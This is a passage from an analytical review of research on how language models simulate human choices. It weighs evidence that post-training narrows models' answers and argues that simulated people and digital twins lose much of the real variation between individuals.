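This is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Probable text may also be clearer or better organized, and matching answers on correctness doesn't control for those differences. The ratings are also of an assistant's replies to users, and *Verbalized Sampling* averages the log-probability over all the words of each reply, so applying the same α to a one-letter choice between gambles is an extrapolation.

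### Models before and after post-training

If post-training distorts a model's picture of people, the base model should predict human choices better. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The main data were 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. The researchers gave each model the history of the game so far, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, and correlated those probabilities with what the person did.

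The table shows the number of pairs in which each version had the higher correlation. The researchers first dropped pairs in which either model rarely gave valid answers or neither model predicted people well.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games over 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
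| Two-choice games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They also won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked what a human would do, which suggests that post-trained models do not lose only because they give their own answers. Base models still won about five to one when both versions received identical text, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result. Their advantage was larger among larger models, at least up to the largest tested, which had roughly 70 billion parameters.

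Post-trained models did better than base models where there was no history to react to, which included one-shot games, lotteries, and even the first round of bargaining, where they won 61 to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward cooperative and fair answers, while people who have been cheated retaliate. They call the effect a normative bias, using "normative" to mean both socially approved behavior and the solutions of game theory.

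In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions correlated at 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium on average, compared with 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's own choices. Moving toward the equilibrium therefore brought the models closer to people, but by this measure the post-trained models' predictions were still less rational than people's choices.

These comparisons are a poor measure of spread, because correlation hardly penalizes a model for making every prediction too extreme. They also suggest that post-training does more than sharpen the probabilities. With two options, sharpening by raising the probabilities to a power does not change the order of the decisions, so the offer that the base model rated most likely to be accepted is still rated most likely. More extreme predictions would lower the correlation somewhat, but in the bargaining game the median drop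 in correlation was 0.36 for models with 14 billion parameters or more. A drop that large suggests that post-training also changed which offers the models predicted people would accept.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares the full distribution of a model's answers with that of human answers. It combines 20 datasets, from risky choices and moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human shares, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and became a loss once the entropy of the human answers passed about 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a 76/24 split, so a 70/30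 question falls in the range where post-training lowers the score.

The correlation between human disagreement and the gain from post-training was −0.942, but it was calculated on questions grouped by level of disagreement, which averages out most of the scatter. Any model with nearly even predictions would also do well on divisive questions and badly on the rest, so the pattern doesn't show that base models accurately predict how people differ.

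Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training lost 1.74 points by narrowing the answers and gained 6.46 in other ways, probably through better instruction-following. They complicated this comparison by reading token probabilities from the base models but asking the post-trained models to state percentages. Stated percentages matched people much better than the post-trained models' token probabilities did, so the loss from narrowing is probably larger for anyone who simulates individuals one answer at a time.

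*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses a simpler task that involves no human data. Post-trained models had to pick among options so that their picks would be spread evenly over many calls, but more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one at a temperature of 1. Every option was equally correct, so better reasoning can't explain why the models favored one. The paper attributes the failure to post-training for instruction following.

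Post-training does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can increase or decrease variety. The derivation above applies to training on a reward, but "post-training" usually covers both kinds of training, so comparing a base model with its finished version can't show which kind narrowed the answers.

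### Guesses and purchases with no correct answer

The number-guessing game shows where answers cluster in more detail than a choice between two options. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the two-thirds version on six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each size's guesses fell at one or two points, such as 50, 33, 22 or 0. Human guesses average 36.7 and spread across these points, with a large cluster between about 22 and 33 and a smaller one around 50 and above.

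The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model probably started its calculation from the top of the range. It is neither the equilibrium nor a number around which people cluster, so a researcher who saw the model's narrow spread could not assume that it had settled on the most common human guess.

Pooling different set-ups of the model raised relative dispersion from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for human players. If this measure is proportional to the standard deviation, the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread rose from about 0.55 to 0.90. Teo argues that the missing variation lies between players, who reason to different depths. Pooling adds lasting differences between simulated players, but these come from software settings and need not match the differences among people,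 even when the total spread is right.

The same study contains evidence against the training explanation. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot, the post-trained models contributed more in the first round than the base models, but the spread of contributions was practically the same (standardized effect −0.001, standard error 0.005). In this family of models, post-training changed the typical answer without making the answers more alike. This result covers only one family and one game, so it doesn't overturn the broader comparisons, but it shows that narrow answers need not come from post-training.

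Newer models do not consistently predict individual guesses better than older ones. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang and colleagues gave models a person's decisions in other games and asked them to predict that person's guess. The average error was 19.9 for Claude Opus 5, 30.4 for GPT 5.6 Terra and 23.4 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. These errors measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the newer models' predictions also bunch together.

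Shopping is closer to the choices from which a program might infer what someone wants. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished 2010 survey of instant noodle purchases in Korea, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. The 52 respondents, all in their twenties, considered 12 promotions and said for each whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The researchers gave ten models the same questions, with the respondents' profiles in the prompt.

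The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance for the number of packs. This is the average number of packs by which answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. They compared the models with two artificial predictors built from the human data.

| Predictor | Average distance from human answers, in packs |
|---|---|
| All human answers pooled, ignoring the promotion | 0.641 |
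| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 1.467 |
| Everyone buys the average number for that promotion | 2.665 |

Eight of the ten models fell between the two artificial predictors, and seven of those eight were closer to the one in which everybody buys the same number. The other two did worse than both predictors. The distance grows when either the average or the spread is wrong, so it can't prove underdispersion alone. The two errors are easier to separate for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose averages were off by only 0.73 packs but whose distributions were off by 1.81, so at least 1.08 packs of the distance came from getting the shape wrong.

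These results are hard to explain by too much rationality, because nobody can say that five packs of noodles is the correct number. When asked whether to buy at all, four models answered yes under every promotion, while about 95% of people did. The exception was brand choice, where the best models came closer to the human shares than the pooled human answers did, perhaps because the prompt listed how strongly each respondent preferred each brand. However, the profiles also gave each person's weekly noodle consumption, yet the quantities still bunched. Moon and colleagues found that asking the models to reason before answering made the overall match worse, as it did for some models' predictions of people's choices between gambles in choices13k.

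### Questions whose usual answer is wrong

Many findings of narrow answers fit both views equally well. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50 of 100 boxes in a game where each box earns money but one hidden bomb destroys all the winnings. Half is an obvious number to pick when unsure, but it also maximizes expected value, because opening k boxes earns k with probability 1 − k/100, and the product is largest at 50.

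Only questions that most people get wrong can distinguish between the views. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) collected 16 such questions from the psychology literature. In the first version of one question, people are told they have received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, they are told they have received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

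Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the most common human mistake), or neither. Six questions concerned preferences, like the example, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence. The table shows how many questions each of the four large models answered in the stated way more than half the time.

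| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were less rational on preference questions and more rational on belief questions. The small Claude 3 Haiku was mostly rational on three preference questions, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on none. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two questions, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Newer models were significantly more human-like on preferences, but the increase with size was not significant.

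Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. The formula for post-training can fit both results. Suppose the base model gives a common mistake 70% of the time and the correct answer 30%. Typicality bias at the strength used above raises the odds in favor of the mistake to 32 to 1. The merit term offsets this if raters reward correctness. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.18, the two answers are equally likely when raters would choose the correct one on merit alone about 65% of the time. Above that level, the model's answers concentrate on the correct one. Where raters see no correct answer, as with many matters of taste, they concentrate on the most typical one.

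The distinction between beliefs and preferences reconciles the views only in part, because it has exceptions. The gambles in choices13k are preference questions, yet models that reasoned first followed expected value. Zhang and Ma's digital twins still committed the conjunction fallacy, which is an error of belief. Bini and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value of a random series almost rationally but made the human mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

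As with the ultimatum game, whether a model gives the usual human answer may depend more on how often people have written about that answer than on the kind of question. The preference questions are famous, whereas the thousands of gambles in choices13k are easy to work out but have no well-known human answer to recall. This would also explain why the same model can look typical on one set of gambles and rational on another.

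Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human ratings is untested because all twelve of their models had already gone through post-training. The lottery comparison by Shapira and colleagues, in which post-training improved predictions in 62 of 90 pairs, comes closest to a test. But the win counts don't show whether the improvement came from lotteries where most people choose the option with the higher expected value or from those where most don't.

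## The view that a narrow model of people is good enough

One defense of narrow models is that missing variation matters only for some uses. A social scientist may want to know whether a message changes behavior or which of two groups cooperates more, and a simulated population can get that right even if its members are too much alike. Another defense, which applies to preference inference itself, is that people also tend to treat others' choices as rational, so a model that does the same draws the conclusions a human observer would.

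### Averages and directions of effect

Experiments that compare groups provide the best evidence for the first defense. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of the material, then predicted the effects by comparing the simulated responses across versions. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which equaled or beat human forecasters. Woike and co-authors found something similar without simulating a population. GPT-4's forecasts for a large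 experiment on emotions and gender correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for forecasts by 119 experts.

An effect of this kind is a difference between two averages:

effect = average answer with the treatment − average answer without it

If every simulated person gave the average answer for their group, answers within each group would not vary, but the effect would still be right. A high correlation doesn't require the predicted effects to be the right size either. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites Ashokkumar and colleagues as evidence that models can rank effects correctly while misjudging their size.

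*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models matched the direction of a human effect but not always its size. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and about half of them saw an AI-generated accuracy label with each headline. The labels raised people's ratings slightly, and all three models tested reproduced the direction of this effect. Its size, measured as partial η², was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.168 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Partial η² compares the variation that the labels explain with the variation left unexplained, so answers that vary too little inflate it even when the labels shift ratings by the right number of points.

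The defense is weaker for choices between two options, because the average then determines the spread, and a model that gets the spread wrong also gets the average wrong. Suppose a treatment raises the share of people who choose B from 30% to 40%. If every simulated person gives the most common answer, the simulated share is 0% with and without the treatment, and the effect disappears. The effect in Park and colleagues' discount question also disappeared, because all the simulated people chose to travel.

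Even if a simulation's averages are right, a real experiment planned from it will be too small if the simulated spread is too narrow. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If the simulated standard deviation is 0.4 times the real one, the calculation gives 0.4² = 0.16 of the true number, or 160 people for an experiment that needs 1,000. This follows from the arithmetic, and none of these studies measured it.

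### When the average person is enough

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that simulated people who behave like real people on average, but differ too little from one another, can still support claims about the qualitative behavior of the group, such as whether a pattern emerges at all. They urge caution about exact shares and frequencies, and warn against reading meaning into what any one simulated person does.

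Their rule of thumb is to imagine replacing everyone with the population average and ask whether the research question still has an answer. Two questions that pass this test are whether a market can reach a stable price and which way average opinion moves. Thomas Schelling's model of housing also passes, because neighborhoods become segregated even when all residents have the same preferences about their neighbors.

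The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows why a simulation can need the right spread of behavior as well as the right average. In a crowd of 100 people, each will join a riot once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 are rioting. On average, a person needs 49.5 others to have joined. If everyone needed that many, nobody would start, so a simulation with the right average and no spread would predict no riot.

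Other defenders of simulation also attach conditions. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues (2025) call simulation a promising research method if researchers manage problems such as bias and a lack of diversity. They therefore treat missing variation as a problem to solve rather than as harmless. Grossmann and colleagues (2023) and Bail (2024) see language models as tools for working out how social dynamics arise and for testing interventions where the stakes are high. Li and colleagues (2025) and Kozlowski and Evans (2024) want researchers to validate a simulation before they rely on it.

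A problem for the argument from averages is that only human data can show that the average is right. Teo's largest Qwen model always guessed the same number, so it had too little spread, and its average was also wrong. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with human behavior. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variance than among people. Only four of the nine studies whose questions depended most on differences between people checked both the average and the variance.

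Wu and colleagues further object that when everyone in a model behaves alike, a researcher can often calculate the outcome without a simulation. Simulating many people is therefore least useful in the cases where missing variation does the least harm.

### Whether models keep the pattern of differences

A model that shrinks all differences by the same proportion would still show which groups vary most. Powdthavee tested this with the World Values Survey, in which 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Powdthavee gave each of six models every person's profile, including family, work, income and attitudes but not happiness or life satisfaction, and asked for the answer that person would most likely give.

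Real people's satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the rich. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation within each of ten income groups, then divided it by that source's average standard deviation, which removes any proportional shrinkage. The table gives the spread ratio, based on the average standard deviation within income groups, and how much the spread declines per income step, as a percentage of each source's average spread.

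| Source | Spread ratio | Decline in spread per income step |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.40 | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.41 | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.44 | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.45 | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 6.3% |

All six models reproduced the decline. The slopes for Claude and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from the human slope, while the other four models exaggerated the decline. No model exactly matched the human pattern across all ten groups. For example, Claude's spread in the richest group was 22% above its average, while the human spread in that group was close to the human average.

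The pattern also partly held across countries. Powdthavee measured how steeply spread changed with income in each of 65 countries and territories, leaving out Iraq, where many people's recorded income and satisfaction were nearly identical. The rank correlation between human and simulated slopes, which compares only the order of the countries, ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 depending on the model. The simulated slopes therefore often reflected where income mattered more for spread, but they would still put many countries in the wrong order.

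Some of the narrowness comes from the task. People with the same profile differ, so even an ideal forecaster who gave the average answer for each profile would produce answers that vary less than people's. For such a forecaster, the spread ratio equals the correlation between forecasts and actual answers. If the profile explained 20% of the variance in satisfaction, the ratio would be √0.2, or about 0.45, which is close to what most of the models produced. Powdthavee found that two standard regression methods, trained on the survey's own satisfaction answers, also shrank the spread while keeping much of its pattern across incomes.

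A follow-up with 2,000 of the respondents suggests that the models did not simply apply a rule that poor people vary more. When Powdthavee changed only the stated income, Claude's predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per income step, but the spread of predictions did not steadily decline. Removing income from the profiles left the original decline in spread almost unchanged, so much of it must come from other details in the profiles. Poorer people's profiles probably differ in ways that matter more for satisfaction, which makes the predictions for them vary more.

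The models thus kept differences that a profile can explain but lost much of the variation among people with similar profiles. That may be acceptable for deciding where to look for inequality. But Powdthavee found that the models often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied, and does not consider simulated populations a reliable substitute for human data, especially when such numbers matter. Preference inference also depends on the lost variation, because the likelihood has to cover everything that people with the same preference might do.

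### Cooperation without matching individuals

A study of repeated choices shows that simulated behavior can look plausible in total but be wrong for individuals. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier human experiment with simulated players in place of people. Each player is linked to neighbors in a network and chooses every round whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. For each pair of neighbors, two cooperators earn 7 each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors both get nothing.

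One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbors each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbors each. In a second version of each network, the neighbors changed every round. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid and kept a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation rate came closest to the human rate. The simulation reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilization. With fixed neighbors, it also reproduced the finding that cooperation was similar on both networks.

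The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated, averaged over players, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Simulated players | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbors | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) | 0.41 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbors | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) | 0.94 |
| Grid, changing neighbors | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) | 0.22 |
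| Uneven, changing neighbors | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) | 0.43 |

The match in collective behavior is looser than it first appears. Even with the best of nine models, the averages differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and levels of cooperation varied widely between the models. Players differed from one another far too little in three of the four cases. The exception was the uneven network with fixed neighbors, perhaps because players' situations there stay different over time.

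The simulated players also followed different rules from the human players. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated how likely a player was to cooperate given what the neighbors had done in the previous round. For players on the fixed grid who had just cooperated, the simulated probabilities typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points. Simulated players who had just defected responded to neighbors' cooperation in the opposite direction from humans. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones who chose at random reduced the 40-point difference to about 26 points, so adding noise did not make the simulated rule match the human one.

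The main objection to using the first defense for preference inference is that different rules of behavior can produce similar totals. Suppose a learner watches one player to find out whether that player values cooperation for its own sake or cooperates only when others do. The evidence is how the player responds when neighbors defect, so the learner's likelihood must be accurate about that response. A realistic overall cooperation rate doesn't ensure this. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say that matching totals may be informative for forecasting a limited collective outcome under conditions close to those already tested, but not for understanding how individuals respond to incentives.

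### Reading choices as human observers do

The second defense does not depend on averages. In the choices13k experiment, models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they actually do. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, inferring preferences from choices.

They took 47 decisions from the 2017 study by Jern and colleagues described earlier, which involved candies and electric shocks. The chosen group always included item X, and the human observers ranked all 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For example, choosing X over A is weaker evidence than choosing X over both A and B.

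GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of 47 decisions at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare them two at a time. Each ranking took 1,081 comparisons, and a decision's rank depended on how many it won. They shuffled the descriptions and the order of the options so that a model could not easily rely on having read about the original study. For most models, they collected as many rankings as there were human observers, 43 for candies and 42 for shocks.

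When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks, which make the problem harder. Without reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51, so this resemblance, like the excessive rationality in the gambles, depended on the model reasoning first.

Liu and colleagues also compared the rankings with two versions of a rational observer, who uses Bayes' rule and expects people to choose better options more often. One version ranks decisions by the expected value of X to the person, and the other by the probability that X is the person's favorite item. Human rankings correlated with both at 0.98 for candies, and at 0.90 and 0.93 for shocks. GPT-4o's ranking for shocks correlated less with the two versions (0.68 and 0.74) than with people's ranking, which suggests that GPT-4o uses some of the same shortcuts as people and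 doesn't only calculate.

The case for a narrow model of people is that people will find its conclusions natural. If someone picks X over several alternatives, a friend would conclude that they like X, and the person may expect an assistant to conclude the same. Liu and colleagues distinguish alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behavior, and suggest training a separate model for each. Only the model for simulating people should include habits such as accepting a worse result to save effort. Liu and colleagues consider the models they tested unsuited to simulating human choices.

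### Why agreement with observers is not accuracy

The experiment compared GPT-4o's conclusions about the person choosing with those of human observers, but it never checked either set against what that person liked. The human observers did not know the value of any item. If someone took an item because it was nearest, a human observer and GPT-4o could both conclude that the person liked it, and their agreement would count as a success.

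People also overestimate one another's rationality, so a model could correlate highly with human observers because both make the same mistaken assumption. Testing the model's accuracy would require choices by people whose goals or preferences the researchers already know, as in the work of Ghosal and colleagues. Researchers could also ask the choosers to rate the candies separately and check whether the inferred preferences match those ratings.

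The use of rankings is a separate limitation. Suppose there are five candies, and before any choice each is equally likely to be a person's favorite, so the probability for X is 0.2. The person then chooses X from n single candies. If they always pick the one they like best, the probability that X is their favorite of all five rises to n/5. If they instead pick at random a share ε of the time, it rises only to

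P(X is the favorite) = (1 − ε) × n/5 + ε × 1/5

| Decision | Never random (ε = 0) | Random half the time (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| X chosen over one other candy | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| X chosen over two other candies | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both assumptions put the second decision above the first, so two observers who disagreed about how often people choose at random could still produce the same ranking. The comparison with rational observers doesn't resolve this either, because they use the Boltzmann-rational model with β fixed at 1, which already allows for mistakes. A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that GPT-4o judges the relative strength of these clues as people do. But whether a program should order X for someone without asking depends on whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.4, and the ranking is the same in both cases.

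## How much real human variation the models miss

A spread ratio measures how much variation is missing, but not whether simulated people differ from one another in the ways real people do. Researchers can check both with digital twins, because they can compare each twin with the person it simulates.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, published in *Science Advances* in September 2026. They brought back 1,784 Twin-2K-500 participants for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share a particular article. GPT-4.1 then acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions.

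The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The difference was statistically significant on 140 of those 154 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Peng and colleagues compared each twin with its own person using two measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, then averaged the results, to measure whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

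| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 background facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's whole record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance in people's answers. Using the whole record instead of the 14 background facts raised the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy.

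The study names five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins' answers stay too close to those of the model they run on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those the model gave with an empty persona, and 0.252 away from those of the people they simulated. Another distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those the model gave when it had only the 14 background facts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes this as answering as an average woman instead of an individual woman.

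The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from moderate. The narrow range of the twins' answers may explain some of this, because a twin that answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from people who answer near its ends.

A fourth distortion, ideological bias, shifts the twins' average answers. For example, twins were more likely than the people they simulated to say that others can be trusted, and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.

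The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins knew far more than people about fees and surcharges. Unlike people, they also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. People showed the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. Twins showed the reverse pattern, with a strong effect for organ donation, the subject of a famous 2003 study of defaults. This fits the earlier suggestion that models reproduce a human habit when people have often written about it in that setting.

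Better information about each person may help. A later revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) checks its simulations for these five distortions. Richer self-reports, including interviews, reduced most of them but did not remove them. Hyper-rationality decreased only in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

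### Losing to the average answer

An accuracy of 0.748 is easier to judge alongside that of a simpler method. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested such a baseline on Peng and colleagues' twins and three other datasets. It predicts each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. Although it uses no information about that person, it was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets.

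The table covers questions with ordered answer scales, but the accuracy figures for Twin-2K-500 and SocSci210 also include other kinds of question. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and its exact definition varies between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the human and the simulated answers, then squared the correlation between the results.

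| Dataset and model | Median spread ratio | Accuracy: model / average answer | Differences between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 75.8 / 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 72.7 / 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49 | 71.4 / 73.3 | 1.8% |
| 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 0.99 | 75.3 / 76.6 | 10.8% |

SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments. Its developers trained the model on 170 of them, and the table shows results for the other 40. The median of 0.49 makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out 28 outcomes on which the model gave every simulated person the same answer.

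In three datasets, the simulated standard deviation was typically between half and two-thirds of the human one. The distribution of simulated answers also had the wrong shape. On questions where human answers were lopsided, the simulated answers were lopsided too, but much less than they would have been if the models had only squeezed people's answers toward the average. Stretching the simulated answers back to the right width would therefore not restore the human distribution.

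The exception is the silicon samples that Argyle and colleagues made with GPT-3, which had almost the full human spread (0.99). GPT-3 dates from before post-training became standard, so this fits the view that post-training narrows the answers. But the figure comes from only four questions about political attitudes, and GPT-3 still did worse than the average answer.

The comparison also explains why two studies of similar twins disagreed. Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins performed well compared with people who answered the same questions twice, whereas Peng and colleagues found that twins could barely tell people apart. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the earlier evaluation, people matched their own previous answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The average answer, which uses no information about the individual, scored 75.6, only 6 points lower. The twins scored 72.7, which is 89% of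 the human figure. That looks high only if the average answer, which reaches 93%, is left out.

Few researchers make this check. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favor using language models in place of human participants. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the average answer would have been as a prediction.

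### Lasting differences and noise

If people's answers were mostly noise, no description of a person could predict them, and a weak correlation would be nobody's fault. One round of answers cannot settle this. In Twin-2K-500, however, the same people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of those questions and 2,057 people to divide each answer into four parts:

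answer = question average + general tendency + question-specific difference + noise

A person's general tendency is how far their answers usually lie above or below other people's, whatever the question. Their question-specific difference is the rest of the gap that recurs when they answer the same question again. Suppose the average answer to a question about jazz is 60 out of 100. Someone who tends to answer 5 points higher than others, and rates jazz another 20 points higher, has a stable answer of 85. If they answer 82 one month and 91 the next, the departures from 85 are noise.

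If noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the other, only the stable parts make the two answers move together. After subtracting the question averages, the correlation between first and second answers therefore equals the stable share of the variance:

correlation = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

That correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance around the question averages was stable and 38.8% was noise. The table splits the stable part into components and gives the share of each that two predictors recovered. One predictor is the person's earlier answer to the question, an answer the model was not given.

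| Component | Share of variance | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific differences | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Most of the variation between people is therefore specific to the question, and the model recovered only about a tenth of that part. The earlier answer recovered only 58% because it is itself noisy.

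These figures also show that a lack of noise alone cannot explain the twins' narrow spread. The Twin-2K-500 twins had a spread ratio of 0.58, so the variance of their answers was about 0.58² = 0.34 of the human variance. Lasting differences between people make up 0.61 of the human variance. Even if all the differences between the twins were lasting, the twins would have only a little over half as much lasting variation as the people. This calculation is rough because 0.58 is a median over questions, but the gap is wide.

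The split between stable differences and noise comes from one dataset. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make noise look smaller than it is. Differences that last four weeks also may not last a year. The 49 questions all use ordered scales, so the shares could differ for gambles or purchases. Ahn and colleagues assume the same 61.2% for Peng and colleagues' studies, where each person answered only once. On that assumption, the twins recovered 9% of the question-specific differences in those studies.

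### What more information about a person adds

A longer persona helped GPT-4.1 tell people apart in Peng and colleagues' studies. The model explained 0.10% of the differences between people with an empty persona, 2.19% with background facts and 4.44% with the whole record. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the share never exceeded 0.036%. The original predictions therefore reflected some real information about individual people, though not much. Other models given the whole record, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.19% and 3.44%.

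The records themselves may contain little information that would help the twins predict participants' answers. Ahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same records to ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and training it on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the differences in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. Those figures are two to three times the language models', but the language models were not given anyone's answers to the questions they were predicting.

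Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with XGBoost, a machine-learning method. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 people its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins therefore predicted about as well as a method trained on a small new study, without requiring one. Both comparisons suggest that the language model doesn't use some of the information in the record, and that even a method trained on answers to the questions being predicted can't recover most of the stable differences between people from it.

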